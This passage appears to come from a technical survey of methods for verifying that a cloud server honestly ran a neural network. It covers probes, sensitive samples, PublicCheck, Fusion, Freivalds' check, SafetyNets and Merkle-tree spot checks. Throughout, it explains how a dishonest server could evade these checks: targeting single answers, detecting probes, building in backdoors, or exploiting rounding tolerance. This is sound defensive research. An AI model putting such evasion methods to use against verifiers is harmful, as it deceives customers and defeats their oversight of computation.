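The paper reports a confidence of 1 for every honest service and 0 for every attack. But by its formula, input masking on ResNet-50 should have a confidence of 0.10, which is still low enough to reject. The distances for honest services are tiny, but the auditor's and the customer's photographs were two halves of one test set. The distances would probably be larger for a customer whose photographs differ from the auditor's.

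Input masking fails because each forged layer comes directly from the photograph. In a real network, each layer is computed from the one before, so neighbouring layers share more information. On ResNet-18, for example, the last two layers share 2.66 bits in the honest network and 0.02 in the forgery. A server could instead make each forged layer a noisier version of the previous one and adjust the noise to match all nine values, but the tests did not include that attack.

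The published values are not accurate measurements of information. For ResNet-18, the recorded I(X;T) is −0.13 for the fourth layer and 0.29 for the fifth. True mutual information is never negative, and the fifth layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the fourth, because it is computed from the fourth. The estimator partly explains these errors. It comes from *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, and uses distances between neighbouring data points. For unrelated quantities, its results fluctuate randomly around zero. Compression also loses information. The values can still work as a fingerprint if honest runs reproduce them.

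### Why one altered answer can escape

The tests used 5,000 photographs. Estimators of this kind average over all the data points, as *MIC* (2008) explains, so each photograph has a weight of 0.02%. Ignoring small effects on neighbouring points, even a forged layer output that changed its own term by 20 bits would move the average by only 0.004 bits, well below the tolerance of 0.3.

Many forgeries could also pass. Assuming, as a rough guess, that the distance grows in proportion to the share of forged answers, a provider could use input masking for about one CIFAR-10 photograph in ten and keep a confidence of 1. A tolerance of 0.1 would reduce that to about one in 28, and the honest distances in the table would still pass.

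Changing only the final class is easier still. A server can run the right model, keep the genuine layer outputs for the auditor and tell the customer "dog" instead of "cat", without changing any of the nine values. Zhu and colleagues also mention the mutual information between the layers and the final result, but they leave it out of the confidence formula and the published tables, and they did not test this attack. The audit should work well against a server that replays old layer outputs for a whole batch, because outputs from unrelated photographs reveal almost nothing about the new photographs.

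The customer only has to do one matrix multiplication to compress its photographs. The provider has to run every saved copy of the network on the auditor's data and archive compressed layer outputs during the service. The auditor's work grows with the square of the number of samples. Zhu and colleagues describe auditing with little data as an unsolved problem.

Other checks on intermediate outputs can judge a single request. SVIP adds about 4 KB to each answer from a language model, and checking takes less than 0.01 seconds. Sun and colleagues calculate that with error rates of 5% per request, combining 30 requests cuts the chance of a wrong verdict on the server to below one in 100,000. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a more direct method. The provider records the values that enter and leave each block of layers, and the client recomputes a block of its choice and compares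 the results. This can expose a forgery in one answer if the client picks an affected block, but the client recomputes the block in a trusted execution environment.

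## Test inputs with known answers and repeated inputs

A verifier can test a server with *probes*, inputs whose correct answers the verifier already knows. It mixes the probes with its real photographs and checks the server's answers to the probes. The verifier needs only the class the server returns for each probe, not a second classifier or access to intermediate outputs.

### Guessing the answers

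Suppose the owner of a network with N_c classes picks each probe so that every class is equally likely. A server that ignores the photographs gets one probe right with probability 1/N_c, whether it guesses, replays stored vectors or always returns "cat". It passes k probes with probability

(1/N_c)^k

With ten classes, this is 10% for one probe, 0.1% for three and one in 100,000 for five.

A server that does a little work passes more often. If it ran a small network that is right 84% of the time, like the convolutional one that Urban and colleagues trained, it would pass five probes in a row 42% of the time and 20 in a row 3% of the time. A server that runs the right model on 90% of inputs and guesses the rest gets 91% of probes right, so the owner needs 49 probes for a 99% chance of catching it.

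The known answer should be the genuine network's recorded output rather than the true label. A genuine network with 94% accuracy would match the true labels of all five random probes only 73% of the time. The network's owner can record its outputs before handing it over, but a customer usually cannot.

Canim and colleagues suggest a test input with a secret answer for customers who suspect an intermediary of substituting another network. The trusted supplier trains its network to recognise an extra class, pictures that contain a hidden message, and publishes a tool that hides the message in any photograph. If a customer submits a picture of a cat containing the message, the supplier's network returns the message class, while a substitute returns "cat". The method assumes that the intermediary cannot build a detector for hidden messages that takes little compute to run. That is doubtful, because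 the intermediary could use the published tool to generate unlimited training examples.

### One falsified answer among many

Probes do not detect a false answer that targets one particular real photograph. Suppose a batch contains 95 real photographs and 5 probes. If the server falsifies one answer at random, it hits a probe 5% of the time. But if its operator wants one known face to pass an identity check, the server can falsify that answer and process the other 99 inputs honestly. It then passes every probe, however many the batch contains. The formula (1/N_c)^k does not apply because the server does not guess on any probe.

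### Sensitive samples

Ordinary probes are also poor at exposing a slightly altered model. Suppose a change to the animal network's weights lowers every cat score by 0.1 and raises every dog score by 0.1. A photograph with scores of (4.0, 2.0, 1.0) is still classified as a cat, but one with scores of (4.0, 3.9, 1.0) is now classified as a dog. Researchers have therefore looked for inputs whose class changes easily.

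He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, search for them with calculus. If W is the list of weights and the server changes it by a small amount Δw, output i changes by approximately

f_i(W + Δw, x) − f_i(W, x) ≈ (∂f_i/∂W) · Δw

The owner does not know Δw, so it looks for an input x that makes the derivatives themselves large:

maximise S(x) = the sum of (∂f_i/∂w_j)² over all outputs i and weights w_j

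Every pixel must stay within its valid range, and x must stay within a distance ε of a real photograph v₀. The algorithm starts at v₀, repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that increases S, and stops when the picture has changed too much or after 1,000 steps.

The formula gives a higher sensitivity, S, for inputs on which the model is nearly tied between classes. He et al. use only the weights of the last layer. For two classes with softmax probabilities p and 1 − p, S is then proportional to [p(1 − p)]² if the values entering that layer stay the same, so an input at p = 0.5 is about 640 times as sensitive as one at p = 0.99.

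One probe may miss a change to the model's weights because some nodes output zero for that probe, and changing the weights attached to those nodes does not affect the answer. The owner therefore generates a pool of candidate probes, 500 in the tests, and repeatedly picks the one that activates the most nodes that earlier picks did not activate.

The table gives the share of trials in which every probe kept its original class, so that the owner missed the change.

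| Change to the model | 1 probe | 2 probes | 3 probes | 8 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Retraining to misread stop signs as anything else | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Retraining to misread stop signs as one chosen sign | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

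For the third change, reaching a miss rate of 0.01% took 3 sensitive samples or 155 ordinary photographs. The figures for compression are less certain, because elsewhere He and colleagues report that a miss rate of 0.1% requires 18 probes. They also seem to have tested only one altered model per row, with many selections of probes, so the rates may not apply to other alterations.

These results use only the class the server returns. When the server also returned its top probability to two decimal places, a single probe missed the backdoor 0.43% of the time instead of 5.93%.

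He et al. guarantee zero false alarms because a deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input. But real servers are not always deterministic. Different processors or software versions can round numbers differently, which is most likely to change the predicted class of probes whose top two classes are nearly tied.

### TamperNN

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, look for inputs near the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs where two classes tie. They compare three ways of making probes with a random choice of test images:

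- **BADV** changes an image x to x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the training loss. This moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the network more wrong. The owner starts with a small ε and increases it until enough images just change class.
- **WGHT** adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the test images whose class changes.
- **GRID** sets every pixel at random to its lowest or highest value. It doesn't need the model or any photographs.

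If each probe changes class with probability p, and the probes are independent, the owner needs

s ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

probes to detect the change with probability c. For c = 99%, this gives 7 probes when p = 0.5 and 459 when p = 0.01. The TamperNN paper gives 6 and 458 because it rounds down.

The table applies the formula to some of the rates measured on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The networks and alterations differ, so only the last two rows can be compared directly.

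| Probe | Change to the model | Share of probes that changed class | Probes needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADV | Small weights set to zero | 79% | 3 |
| WGHT | Brief retraining | About 50% | 7 |
| GRID | Backdoor | 46% | 8 |
| Ordinary test images | Same backdoor | 5% | 86 |

Some changes escape all of these probes. Le Merrer and Trédan set more and more of the small weights in one network to zero. At one low setting, accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, but none of the 100 probes changed class. At a slightly lower setting, the weights changed but accuracy on 10,000 test images did not. A check that uses only the predicted classes cannot detect a change that leaves every class the same. Such a change would not harm the customer's answers, but it might still save the server some computation.

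### PublicCheck

Sensitive samples and BADV require the network's derivatives, and they alter individual pixels, which can leave visible artefacts. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) generates more natural-looking probes, using only the classes the genuine model returns.

They use an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image to a short code and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Changing the code alters features such as texture or colour across the whole picture. The algorithm makes a probe in five steps:

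1. Encode a real photograph as z.
2. Find the smallest change μ to the code that makes the rebuilt image change class.
3. Draw random changes Δz from a normal distribution centred on μ, and decode each z + Δz.
4. Discard images that do not look enough like real photographs of their class, by an automatic measure of visual similarity.
5. Pick one of the remaining images at random and record the genuine model's class for it.

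Wang and colleagues detected every backdoored and compressed model in their tests with five probes. The tests covered digits, faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Seven probes were enough when all of them came from photographs of a single class. Each result averages 1,000 repetitions, so even with no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 0.3%.

The paper also reports that two probes detected 98% of compressed CIFAR-10 models, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive samples. The 84.4% figure is identical to one He and colleagues published for a different network and a different type of compression, so it may not come from a new test.

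PublicCheck generates probes for face images faster than the sensitive-samples method, taking about 9 seconds per probe on a laptop with a graphics processor. Generating 100 sensitive samples and selecting the best 10 took 3,690 seconds. But PublicCheck needs a trusted third party to hold the genuine model, train the autoencoder and supply probes to customers.

### Border inputs for language models

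Le Merrer and Trédan later helped adapt boundary probes to language models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two *tokens* (word fragments) are almost equally likely to begin the reply. A customer can find these prompts without access to the model's weights by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keeping those that produce more than one reply. The customer later sends them again and compares how often each token comes back.

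This method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the text, and Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 commercial services. It compares a service's answers with its earlier ones, so it cannot detect a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. *KBF* (2026) notes that it also needs a stable history, which resellers that often change suppliers do not provide. After a real change, the customer may have to find new border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of prompts for all services.

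### Other causes of a false answer

Sensitive samples, TamperNN and PublicCheck test whether the server holds the right model, but a server with the genuine weights can still replay an old vector, or run the network and then raise the dog score. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), the longer version of the sensitive-samples paper, explicitly excludes dishonest execution and leaves it to other defences, such as trusted execution environments.

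Probes catch replayed, random and altered answers when the server also gives such answers to the probes. They quickly catch a server that replays answers to every input. But detection rates measured on altered models do not apply to a server that switches between honest and false answers.

Honest operators also have such faults. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies for weeks and at the peak affected 16% of requests to one model. A probe that reached an unaffected machine would have passed.

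### When the server recognises probes

A server that can recognise probes can pass every test by answering probes with the genuine model and all other queries with a cheaper or altered one.

Repeated probes are the easiest for a server to recognise, since it only has to keep a record of past inputs. PublicCheck therefore makes each probe for one user and a limited time. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, generating five new probes takes about 10 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 45 seconds for faces.

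New probes may still have features that distinguish them from ordinary inputs. In one test, a detector that looked for images an autoencoder reconstructs poorly caught 91.2% of pixel-altered probes but less than 2.3% of PublicCheck's. A trained classifier did no better than guessing on PublicCheck's probes.

A server could also train its altered model to give the right answers on leaked probes. After training on 1,000 probes per class, an altered model passed more than 80% of new sensitive samples but less than 2% of PublicCheck's probes. However, He and colleagues, who proposed sensitive samples, had found that training on them made the altered model easier to detect, with the miss rate for one probe falling from 12.26% to 4.82%. The two groups used different alterations and training procedures, so an owner should not rely on the more favourable result.

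Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, argue that the problem is more basic. Let Δ be the share of probes that change class after an alteration, minus the share of ordinary inputs that do. They prove that some detector can distinguish the two groups with an average accuracy of at least

(1 + Δ) / 2

If half of the probes change class but only 2% of ordinary photographs do, Δ is 0.48 and the detector is right at least 74% of the time. However natural the probes look, the detector can distinguish them from ordinary photographs by the same tendency to change class that makes them useful.

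In practice, probes were much easier to detect than this minimum. Hoque and colleagues tested five methods, including PublicCheck, against a server that knew which one the owner used. Their detectors had average AUCs of at least 0.989. Once the server answered the recognised probes honestly, all five methods needed more queries than testing with ordinary photographs. A detector trained only on the other four methods did worse on PublicCheck, finding 54% of its probes.

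A server can use a detector to recognise test inputs even if each is used only once, because the detector learns what new test inputs have in common. Unused photographs from the customer's own camera are harder to recognise. They rarely expose a small change to the model, but they work well for catching a server that does not run the model at all.

### Fusion: shuffled copies of every input

Probes leave the real answers unchecked. Dong, Weng and colleagues, in *Fusion*, cover them as well by repeating each real input. They call the method *mix-and-check*, and it works as follows:

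1. The client makes B copies of each of its R real inputs.
2. It adds T public samples with known labels and shuffles all RB + T inputs.
3. The server classifies them without being able to see them.
4. The client accepts the results only if all copies of each real input have the same class and the accuracy on the public samples reaches a threshold, such as 95%.

To falsify one real answer, the server has to be wrong in the same way on all B copies. Suppose it wants to falsify i real inputs. It must then alter exactly the iB copies of those inputs and nothing else. There are C(RB + T, iB) ways to choose iB inputs from the whole batch, and C(R, i) of them consist of complete sets of copies. A server that cannot tell the inputs apart therefore passes with probability

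C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB)

Dong and colleagues derive this probability in two stages. The probability that the altered inputs include no public sample is C(RB, iB) / C(RB + T, iB). Given that, the probability that they form complete sets of copies is C(R, i) / C(RB, iB). Multiplying the two gives C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB).

A batch of eight inputs might contain two public samples and two copies each of three photographs. To falsify one photograph without being detected, the server must alter both copies and nothing else. Of the 28 possible pairs of inputs, three are matching copies, so a server that picks two inputs at random passes with probability 3/28, or 11%. To falsify two photographs, it must pick all four of their copies, and it succeeds in 3 of 70 cases, or 4%.

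If T is at least B, the server can do no better than falsify a single input, so its chance is at most

R / C(RB + T, B)

With 512 real inputs, 5 copies of each and 100 public samples, the batch contains 2,660 inputs. The bound is 512 divided by about 1.1 × 10^15, or 4.6 × 10^−13, which meets the paper's target of 2^−40 (about one in a trillion). With four copies instead of five, the bound would be about 1,250 times higher.

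Larger batches need fewer copies, because the server has more inputs to choose from. All the settings below meet the same target with 100 public samples.

| Real inputs | Copies of each | Total inputs | Runs of the model per real input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 164 | 20.5 |
| 32 | 7 | 324 | 10.1 |
| 128 | 6 | 868 | 6.8 |
| 512 | 5 | 2,660 | 5.2 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 32,868 | 4.0 |
| 524,288 | 3 | 1,572,964 | 3.0 |

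### Why the inputs must be hidden

Fusion hides the inputs with *two-party computation*, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a result together without revealing their data to each other. The client's photographs and the server's weights stay private, and only the client learns the predicted classes.

If the client sent the photographs unencrypted, the server could tell real photographs from public samples by looking for identical files, because each real photograph would appear five times and each public sample once. The server could then falsify all five copies in the same way, answer the public samples honestly and pass the check every time. Cropping or brightening each copy differently would help little, because the server could search for near-duplicates. These changes would also cause false alarms whenever an honest server's network classified two versions of the same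 photograph differently.

Hiding the inputs takes a lot of time and communication. In the 512-input setting, classifying one photograph with ResNet-50 took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of communication over a long-distance connection. In Dong and colleagues' comparison on a small speech network, Fusion was 48 times as fast as LevioSA, another cryptographic protocol that protects against a cheating server.

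### Errors that all copies share

The bound of 2^−40 applies only to a server that treats some inputs in the batch differently. If the server runs the same wrong model on every input, all the copies agree and only the public samples can expose it.

Dong and colleagues found that accuracy measured on 100 samples varied by about 2 percentage points around the true value. With a threshold of 95%, a model with a true accuracy of 96% passes 79% of the time, and a cheaper one with 94% passes 44% of the time. More public samples would distinguish the two models better but require more runs.

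A backdoored model can pass both checks. It gives the same wrong class for every copy of a photograph that contains the trigger, and it is normally accurate on the public samples. A server operator who wants to misclassify one known person could therefore build the error into the model before the batch arrives, without finding that person's photographs among the hidden inputs.

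## Random linear checks on each layer's matrix product

A verifier who has the weights can check the arithmetic behind each answer, which consists almost entirely of weighted sums. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found in *Slalom* that the non-linear steps take about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that can confirm a matrix product, which is a set of weighted sums, with much less work than computing it.

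### Freivalds' check

Write a layer's weights as a matrix W, with one row per node and one column per input value. Put the values that enter the layer into a matrix X, with one column per photograph. The product WX then contains every node's weighted sum for every photograph. The server returns a matrix Y and claims that Y = WX. To test this, the verifier

1. draws a secret row r of random numbers, one per node
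2. multiplies r by W to get a single row, rW
3. accepts Y if rY = (rW)X.

If Y is correct, the two sides are always equal, because r(WX) = (rW)X. In exact arithmetic the false alarm rate is therefore zero.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and X has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 7) and (7, 6), but the server returns (4, 7) and (7, 9). If the verifier has drawn r = (2, 5), then rW = (17, 9), and it compares these numbers:

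| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| rY | 2×4 + 5×7 = 43 | 2×7 + 5×9 = 59 |
| (rW)X | 17×2 + 9×1 = 43 | 17×1 + 9×3 = 44 |

The second column does not match, so the verifier rejects Y.

### Why a false product rarely passes

Let D = Y − WX be the server's error. The false product passes only if rD = 0. If Y is false, D has at least one entry that is not zero. Call it d_i, where i is its row, and write d_1, …, d_m for all the entries in its column. To pass, r must satisfy

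r_1 d_1 + r_2 d_2 + … + r_m d_m = 0

which means that

r_i = −(the sum of r_k d_k over all k other than i) / d_i

We can treat r_i as drawn last, so the right-hand side is already fixed and at most one value of r_i equals it. If the verifier draws r_i uniformly at random from a set S of |S| values, the probability of drawing that value is at most 1/|S|. With k independent rows r, the bound is 1/|S|^k.

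Dividing by d_i requires a *field*, a number system that allows division by anything except zero. The usual choice is the *finite field* of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p.

The bound holds for any false Y that the server chooses without knowing r. It is therefore a soundness error, unlike the detection rates of CheckNet and Fides.

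### Computing rW in advance

Computing the full product of two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, and checking it takes 3n². With n = 1,000, that is 1 billion multiplications compared with 3 million.

For a single photograph, however, X has only one column, so computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing WX and the verifier saves nothing. But the weights don't change between photographs, so the verifier can compute rW once and store it. The table gives the number of multiplications for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 nodes.

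| Method | One photograph | 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute WX | 16,777,216 | 1,677,721,600 |
| Check Y, computing rW now | 16,785,408 | 17,596,416 |
| Check Y with a stored rW | 8,192 | 819,200 |

The check saves computation on convolutional layers even without a stored rW, because a single image gives a matrix X with one column for each filter position.

### From one layer to a whole network

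The verifier cannot apply the check to the network as a whole, because the activation functions between the layers are not linear. It checks the layers one at a time:

1. The server runs the network and returns the weighted sums y₁, y₂, …, y_L for all L layers.
2. The verifier checks y₁ against the photograph.
3. It applies the activation function to y₁ itself, which gives the input to the second layer.
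4. It checks y₂ against that input, and continues in the same way to the last layer.
5. It reads the class from y_L.

A false answer passes with probability at most L/|S|^k. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which draws r from the whole field, proves a bound of this form for networks of fully connected layers, even if the server adapts its answers during the run.

These checks expose replayed, random and altered answers in the same way. If the answer is false, some layer must be the first to have a wrong result. The verifier has already checked every earlier layer, so it has the correct input to this one, and the wrong result will almost certainly fail the check.

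A replayed run fails at the first layer, because yesterday's y₁ does not match today's photograph. The check catches the replay even if both photographs show cats, a case that HashCheck and Fides tend to miss. Random scores fail at the first layer whose output the server makes up. If the server runs the network honestly and then raises the dog score, the last layer fails. A server that uses the February weights fails at the first layer where its results differ from those of the March weights.

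### Weights, traffic and secrecy

The verifier needs either the weights or a stored rW from someone it trusts. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a digest of the weights is not enough, because the verifier cannot compute rW from it. The check therefore suits an owner who rents machines, or a customer who uses a model with public weights. For VGG16, storing rW instead of the weights reduces what the verifier has to keep from 550 MB to 36 MB.

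The server also has to return every layer's results, which CheckNet does not require. For VGG16, these are 13.6 million numbers per photograph, or about 54 MB, which take more than 4 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of this transfer by checking a few nodes instead of whole layers.

The server must not know r. If it knew that r = (2, 5) in the example, it could add 5 to the first entry of a column and subtract 2 from the second. The two changes cancel, since 2×5 − 5×2 = 0, so the false column would pass.

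Storing rW means reusing the same r. Tramèr and Boneh show that n uses raise the soundness error by a factor of at most n. But Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, warn that such a secret leaks over repeated queries. After each rejection, the server can rule out the values of r for which its forgery would have passed. The leak is harmless if the verifier stops using the server, or draws a new r, after the first rejection. The verifier can also draw r only after the answers arrive, as in a protocol in *Prover efficient public verification of dense or sparse/structured matrix-vector multiplication* (2017). It must then compute rW for every batch, so the check saves work only if the batches are large.

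### Rounding

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The result of a long sum then depends slightly on the order of the additions, so rY and (rW)X differ a little even when the server is honest. Cao and Liu (2016), in *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency for outsourcing..."*, found that an earlier outsourcing scheme had overlooked this and would reject correct products.

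The verifier can allow a small difference, but Cao and Liu show that a server can then get a false result accepted by changing one entry by about the size of a rounding error. Such a change alters the predicted class only if two scores are almost exactly tied, although errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

A tolerance also gives larger errors a small chance of passing. Suppose the verifier draws the entries of r from a standard normal distribution, as Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, propose. If a column of errors has length |d| and the tolerance is τ, the column passes with probability of about

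0.8 × τ / |d|

when |d| is much larger than τ. An error 1,000 times the tolerance passes 0.08% of the time with one r, and less than once in a million with two.

The alternative is to use whole numbers. Tramèr and Boneh multiply every weight and input by 256 and round, so a weight of 0.731 becomes 187. They calculate modulo the prime 2^24 − 3, which is large enough to hold every value in the networks they tested. The check is exact again, but it applies to the rounded network. Rounding lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50.

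### SafetyNets

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) checks a whole network without requiring the server to send every layer's results. It uses an *interactive proof*, a series of random questions that the server can answer consistently only if its result is correct.

The core of the proof is the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose the server claims that g(a, b) = 3ab + 2a + 1 adds up to 11 over the four cases in which a and b are 0 or 1. It first sends the sum over b alone, h(a) = 7a + 2. The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 2 + 9 = 11 and picks a random value for a, say 4. The server must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = h(4) = 30, a claim with one fewer variable. After the last round, the verifier only has to evaluate g at one random point. A server that lied about the total would have to send a false h to pass the first check, and a false h is unlikely to agree with the true one at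 a random point.

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so SafetyNets can reduce a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input. It starts at the network's output and works back layer by layer to the input photographs, which the verifier has.

The soundness error was below 2^−30, or about one in a billion. Client and server exchanged less than 8 KB for the proof of a batch of 2,048 inputs. Checking was 8 to 82 times as fast as running the network, and the gain was largest for the largest batches. The proof added 5% to the server's work.

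Those speeds are relative to a version of the network in whole-number arithmetic, which is slow. Tramèr and Boneh put the speed of the largest SafetyNets model, a four-layer speech network, at about 13 inputs per second on a notebook processor. They ran the same model in ordinary arithmetic at more than 3,500 inputs per second on a desktop processor. A client checking proofs at 82 times the slower speed would get through only about 1,070 inputs per second, so it could probably have run this network itself faster.

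SafetyNets also restricts the network's design. Each activation function before the last layer must be a polynomial, so the networks square each value instead of using the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers, which summarise small regions of an image, must add values instead of taking the largest. Repeated squaring produces very large numbers, which makes deep networks difficult, and Ghodsi and colleagues tested only networks with three or four layers.

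### Slalom

Slalom returned to Freivalds' check on every layer, so it could use ordinary activation functions. The verifier is a trusted execution environment on the server's own machine. It sends the matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics processor in the same machine, checks the results, and computes the non-linear steps itself. The large data transfers therefore stay inside one computer.

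Tramèr and Boneh checked each layer twice, with random entries between −2^19 and 2^19. For a network of 50 layers, a false answer has less than a one in 22 billion chance of passing. Slalom was faster than running the whole network in the protected environment, by a factor of up to 20.3 for VGG16 and 3.6 to 6.4 for two versions of MobileNet. The gain is smaller for MobileNet because its layers need so little computation that checking them takes almost as much.

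The check does not depend on the protected environment. Tramèr and Boneh repeated the tests on the same processor in its normal mode, with gains of up to 19.5 times for VGG16 and 8.9 times for MobileNet. The verifier could therefore be any computer the user trusts, although a remote one would also have to wait for the data.

### A client-side scheme for convolutional networks

*Efficient and Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Convolutional Computation for CNN Inference with Untrusted Clouds* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) runs the check on the client's own processor and also hides the photograph from the server. Before each convolutional layer, the client adds random matrices R to the input X and sends the sum to the server, which multiplies it by the weight matrix W. The client applies Freivalds' check to the result, then subtracts WR, which it computed in advance, to recover WX.

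The times below are in seconds per image. The step that hides the input includes computing rW.

| Network | Hide input | Check | Recover result | Total with server | Client alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 2.57 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 7.13 | 626.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 5.95 | 5.36 | 2.07 | 20.05 | 1,584.5 |

Lu and colleagues report speed-ups of 26 to 87 times, but they compare their scheme with a very slow Python program, which took 626 seconds to run ResNet-50. The network needs about 4 billion multiplications for a full-size photograph, so that time would mean about 6.5 million per second, while a laptop processor can do billions. With ordinary software, the client could probably run the whole network in less than the scheme's 7.13 seconds. The reported totals also leave out the time to send each layer's input and output.

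The scheme also has security gaps. The client gets the weights from the server, so the check can show that the server used those weights but not that they belong to the advertised model. A digest of the weights from a trusted owner would fix this. The scheme tests for exact equality, but the prototype uses floating-point numbers, and Lu and colleagues specify no tolerance. They did not test the check against false answers.

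### Large language models on a laptop

Maverick applies the idea to language models with public weights, and needs no stored secret. A client could avoid computing rW for every answer by using an r that is mostly zeros, but it would then miss errors in any node where r is zero. Merbaum and colleagues therefore apply an *error-correcting code*, which turns an error in even one node into errors in at least half the positions of a longer list. If the client checks 31 random positions, the chance that it misses all the errors is less than one in 2 billion. Anyone can encode the weights in advance, but the code used in tests of single matrices produces eight times as many entries as the original weights.

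The server runs the whole model and sends the result of every matrix product, and the client repeats the non-linear steps. Both must do these steps in the same order to get identical results. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the server sends the results of 257 products, totalling 13.8 MB, for each token. A 1 gigabit-per-second connection can therefore carry about nine tokens per second.

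A laptop and a desktop computer generated verified text 81 to 270 times as fast as they could run the model themselves, mainly because the model did not fit in their memory. Neither computer could run Llama 4, which has 400 billion weights, but the laptop generated verified text with it at 7 to 15 tokens per second.

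## Random spot checks on a committed record of the computation

Freivalds' check requires the server to send every layer's results. Anchuri and colleagues avoid this by having the server first send a commitment to its *execution trace*, the list of all values computed inside the network. The verifier then picks nodes at random and recalculates their values.

### Merkle trees

Take a version of the animal network with only two classes, two input values and two hidden layers of two nodes each. Its trace for the cat photograph has eight values:

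| Position | Node | How the network computes it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | From the photograph | 2 |
| 2 | x₂ | From the photograph | 1 |
| 3 | a₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 3 |
| 4 | a₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| 5 | b₁ | a₁ − a₂ | 2 |
| 6 | b₂ | 4a₂ − a₁ | 1 |
| 7 | cat | b₁ + 2b₂ | 4 |
| 8 | dog | 3b₁ − 4b₂ | 2 |

(The hidden nodes also apply ReLU, which has no effect here because none of their totals is negative.)

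The server commits to these values with a *Merkle tree*. The tree needs a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any data into a short string. Anchuri and colleagues use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte strings. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The server hashes each value to get h₁ to h₈. It hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, then hashes those in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈. It hashes the last two together to get the *root*, and sends only the root.

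To *open* b₁ later, the server sends the value 2 and the hashes h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The verifier hashes 2 to get h₅, combines it with h₆ to get h₅₆, and continues up the tree. If the result equals the root, 2 is the value the server committed to at position 5. If the server claimed b₁ = 4 instead, the verifier would get a different root. Each opening needs one hash per level of the tree, so opening one value in a trace of a million needs only 20 hashes.

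### The protocol

1. After training, the owner builds a Merkle tree over the weights and publishes its root.
2. The server runs the network on the photograph and sends the scores and the root of its trace.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which fixes a path. The path starts at a random output node, moves to a random *parent* (one of the nodes that feed into it), and continues in this way to the input.
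4. For each node on the path, the server opens the node's value, the values of all its parents, and the weights that connect them.
5. The verifier checks the openings against the two roots and recalculates each node from its parents.
6. It accepts the answer if every value matches and the opened inputs belong to the photograph.

The verifier never needs the full weights, only the published root.

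Suppose the path in the small network runs from cat to b₂ to a₁. The verifier calculates 2 + 2×1 = 4 for cat, 4×1 − 3 = 1 for b₂ and 2 + 1 = 3 for a₁. All three match, and so do the inputs 2 and 1.

Suppose the server raises the dog score from 2 to 5 before it commits, so that dog wins. The verifier would calculate 3×2 − 4×1 = 2 for that node and reject the answer, but only if the path started at dog, as four of the eight possible paths do.

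The server could also change b₁ from 2 to 4 and compute the rest correctly from there. Cat then gets 4 + 2×1 = 6 and dog gets 3×4 − 4×1 = 8, so dog wins and both output nodes pass the check. The only false node is b₁, which is again on four of the eight paths.

The verifier must choose the path after it receives the root. Cryptographers often avoid a round of messages by having the server derive the random number from its own commitment. *Seal, Then Sample*, which describes a related system for language models, shows that this lets a server keep changing a false value slightly and committing again until the sample misses it. One attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small language model GPT-2. Anchuri and colleagues leave removing this round of messages from their protocol as an open problem.

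### Why a path is better than isolated nodes

Anchuri and colleagues first considered a simpler test that picks single nodes at random from the whole trace. They rejected it because, in their experiments, the traces of two different models diverged mainly in the late layers. A node from an early layer would therefore probably pass even if the final answer was false.

A path is better because it includes one node from every layer. In a fully connected network, every node in one layer is a parent of every node in the next, so picking a random path is the same as picking one node from each layer independently at random. The connections along the path reduce the number of openings but do not make the test stricter. In the small network, where every layer has two nodes, checking three different nodes picked at random would also find a single false node half the time.

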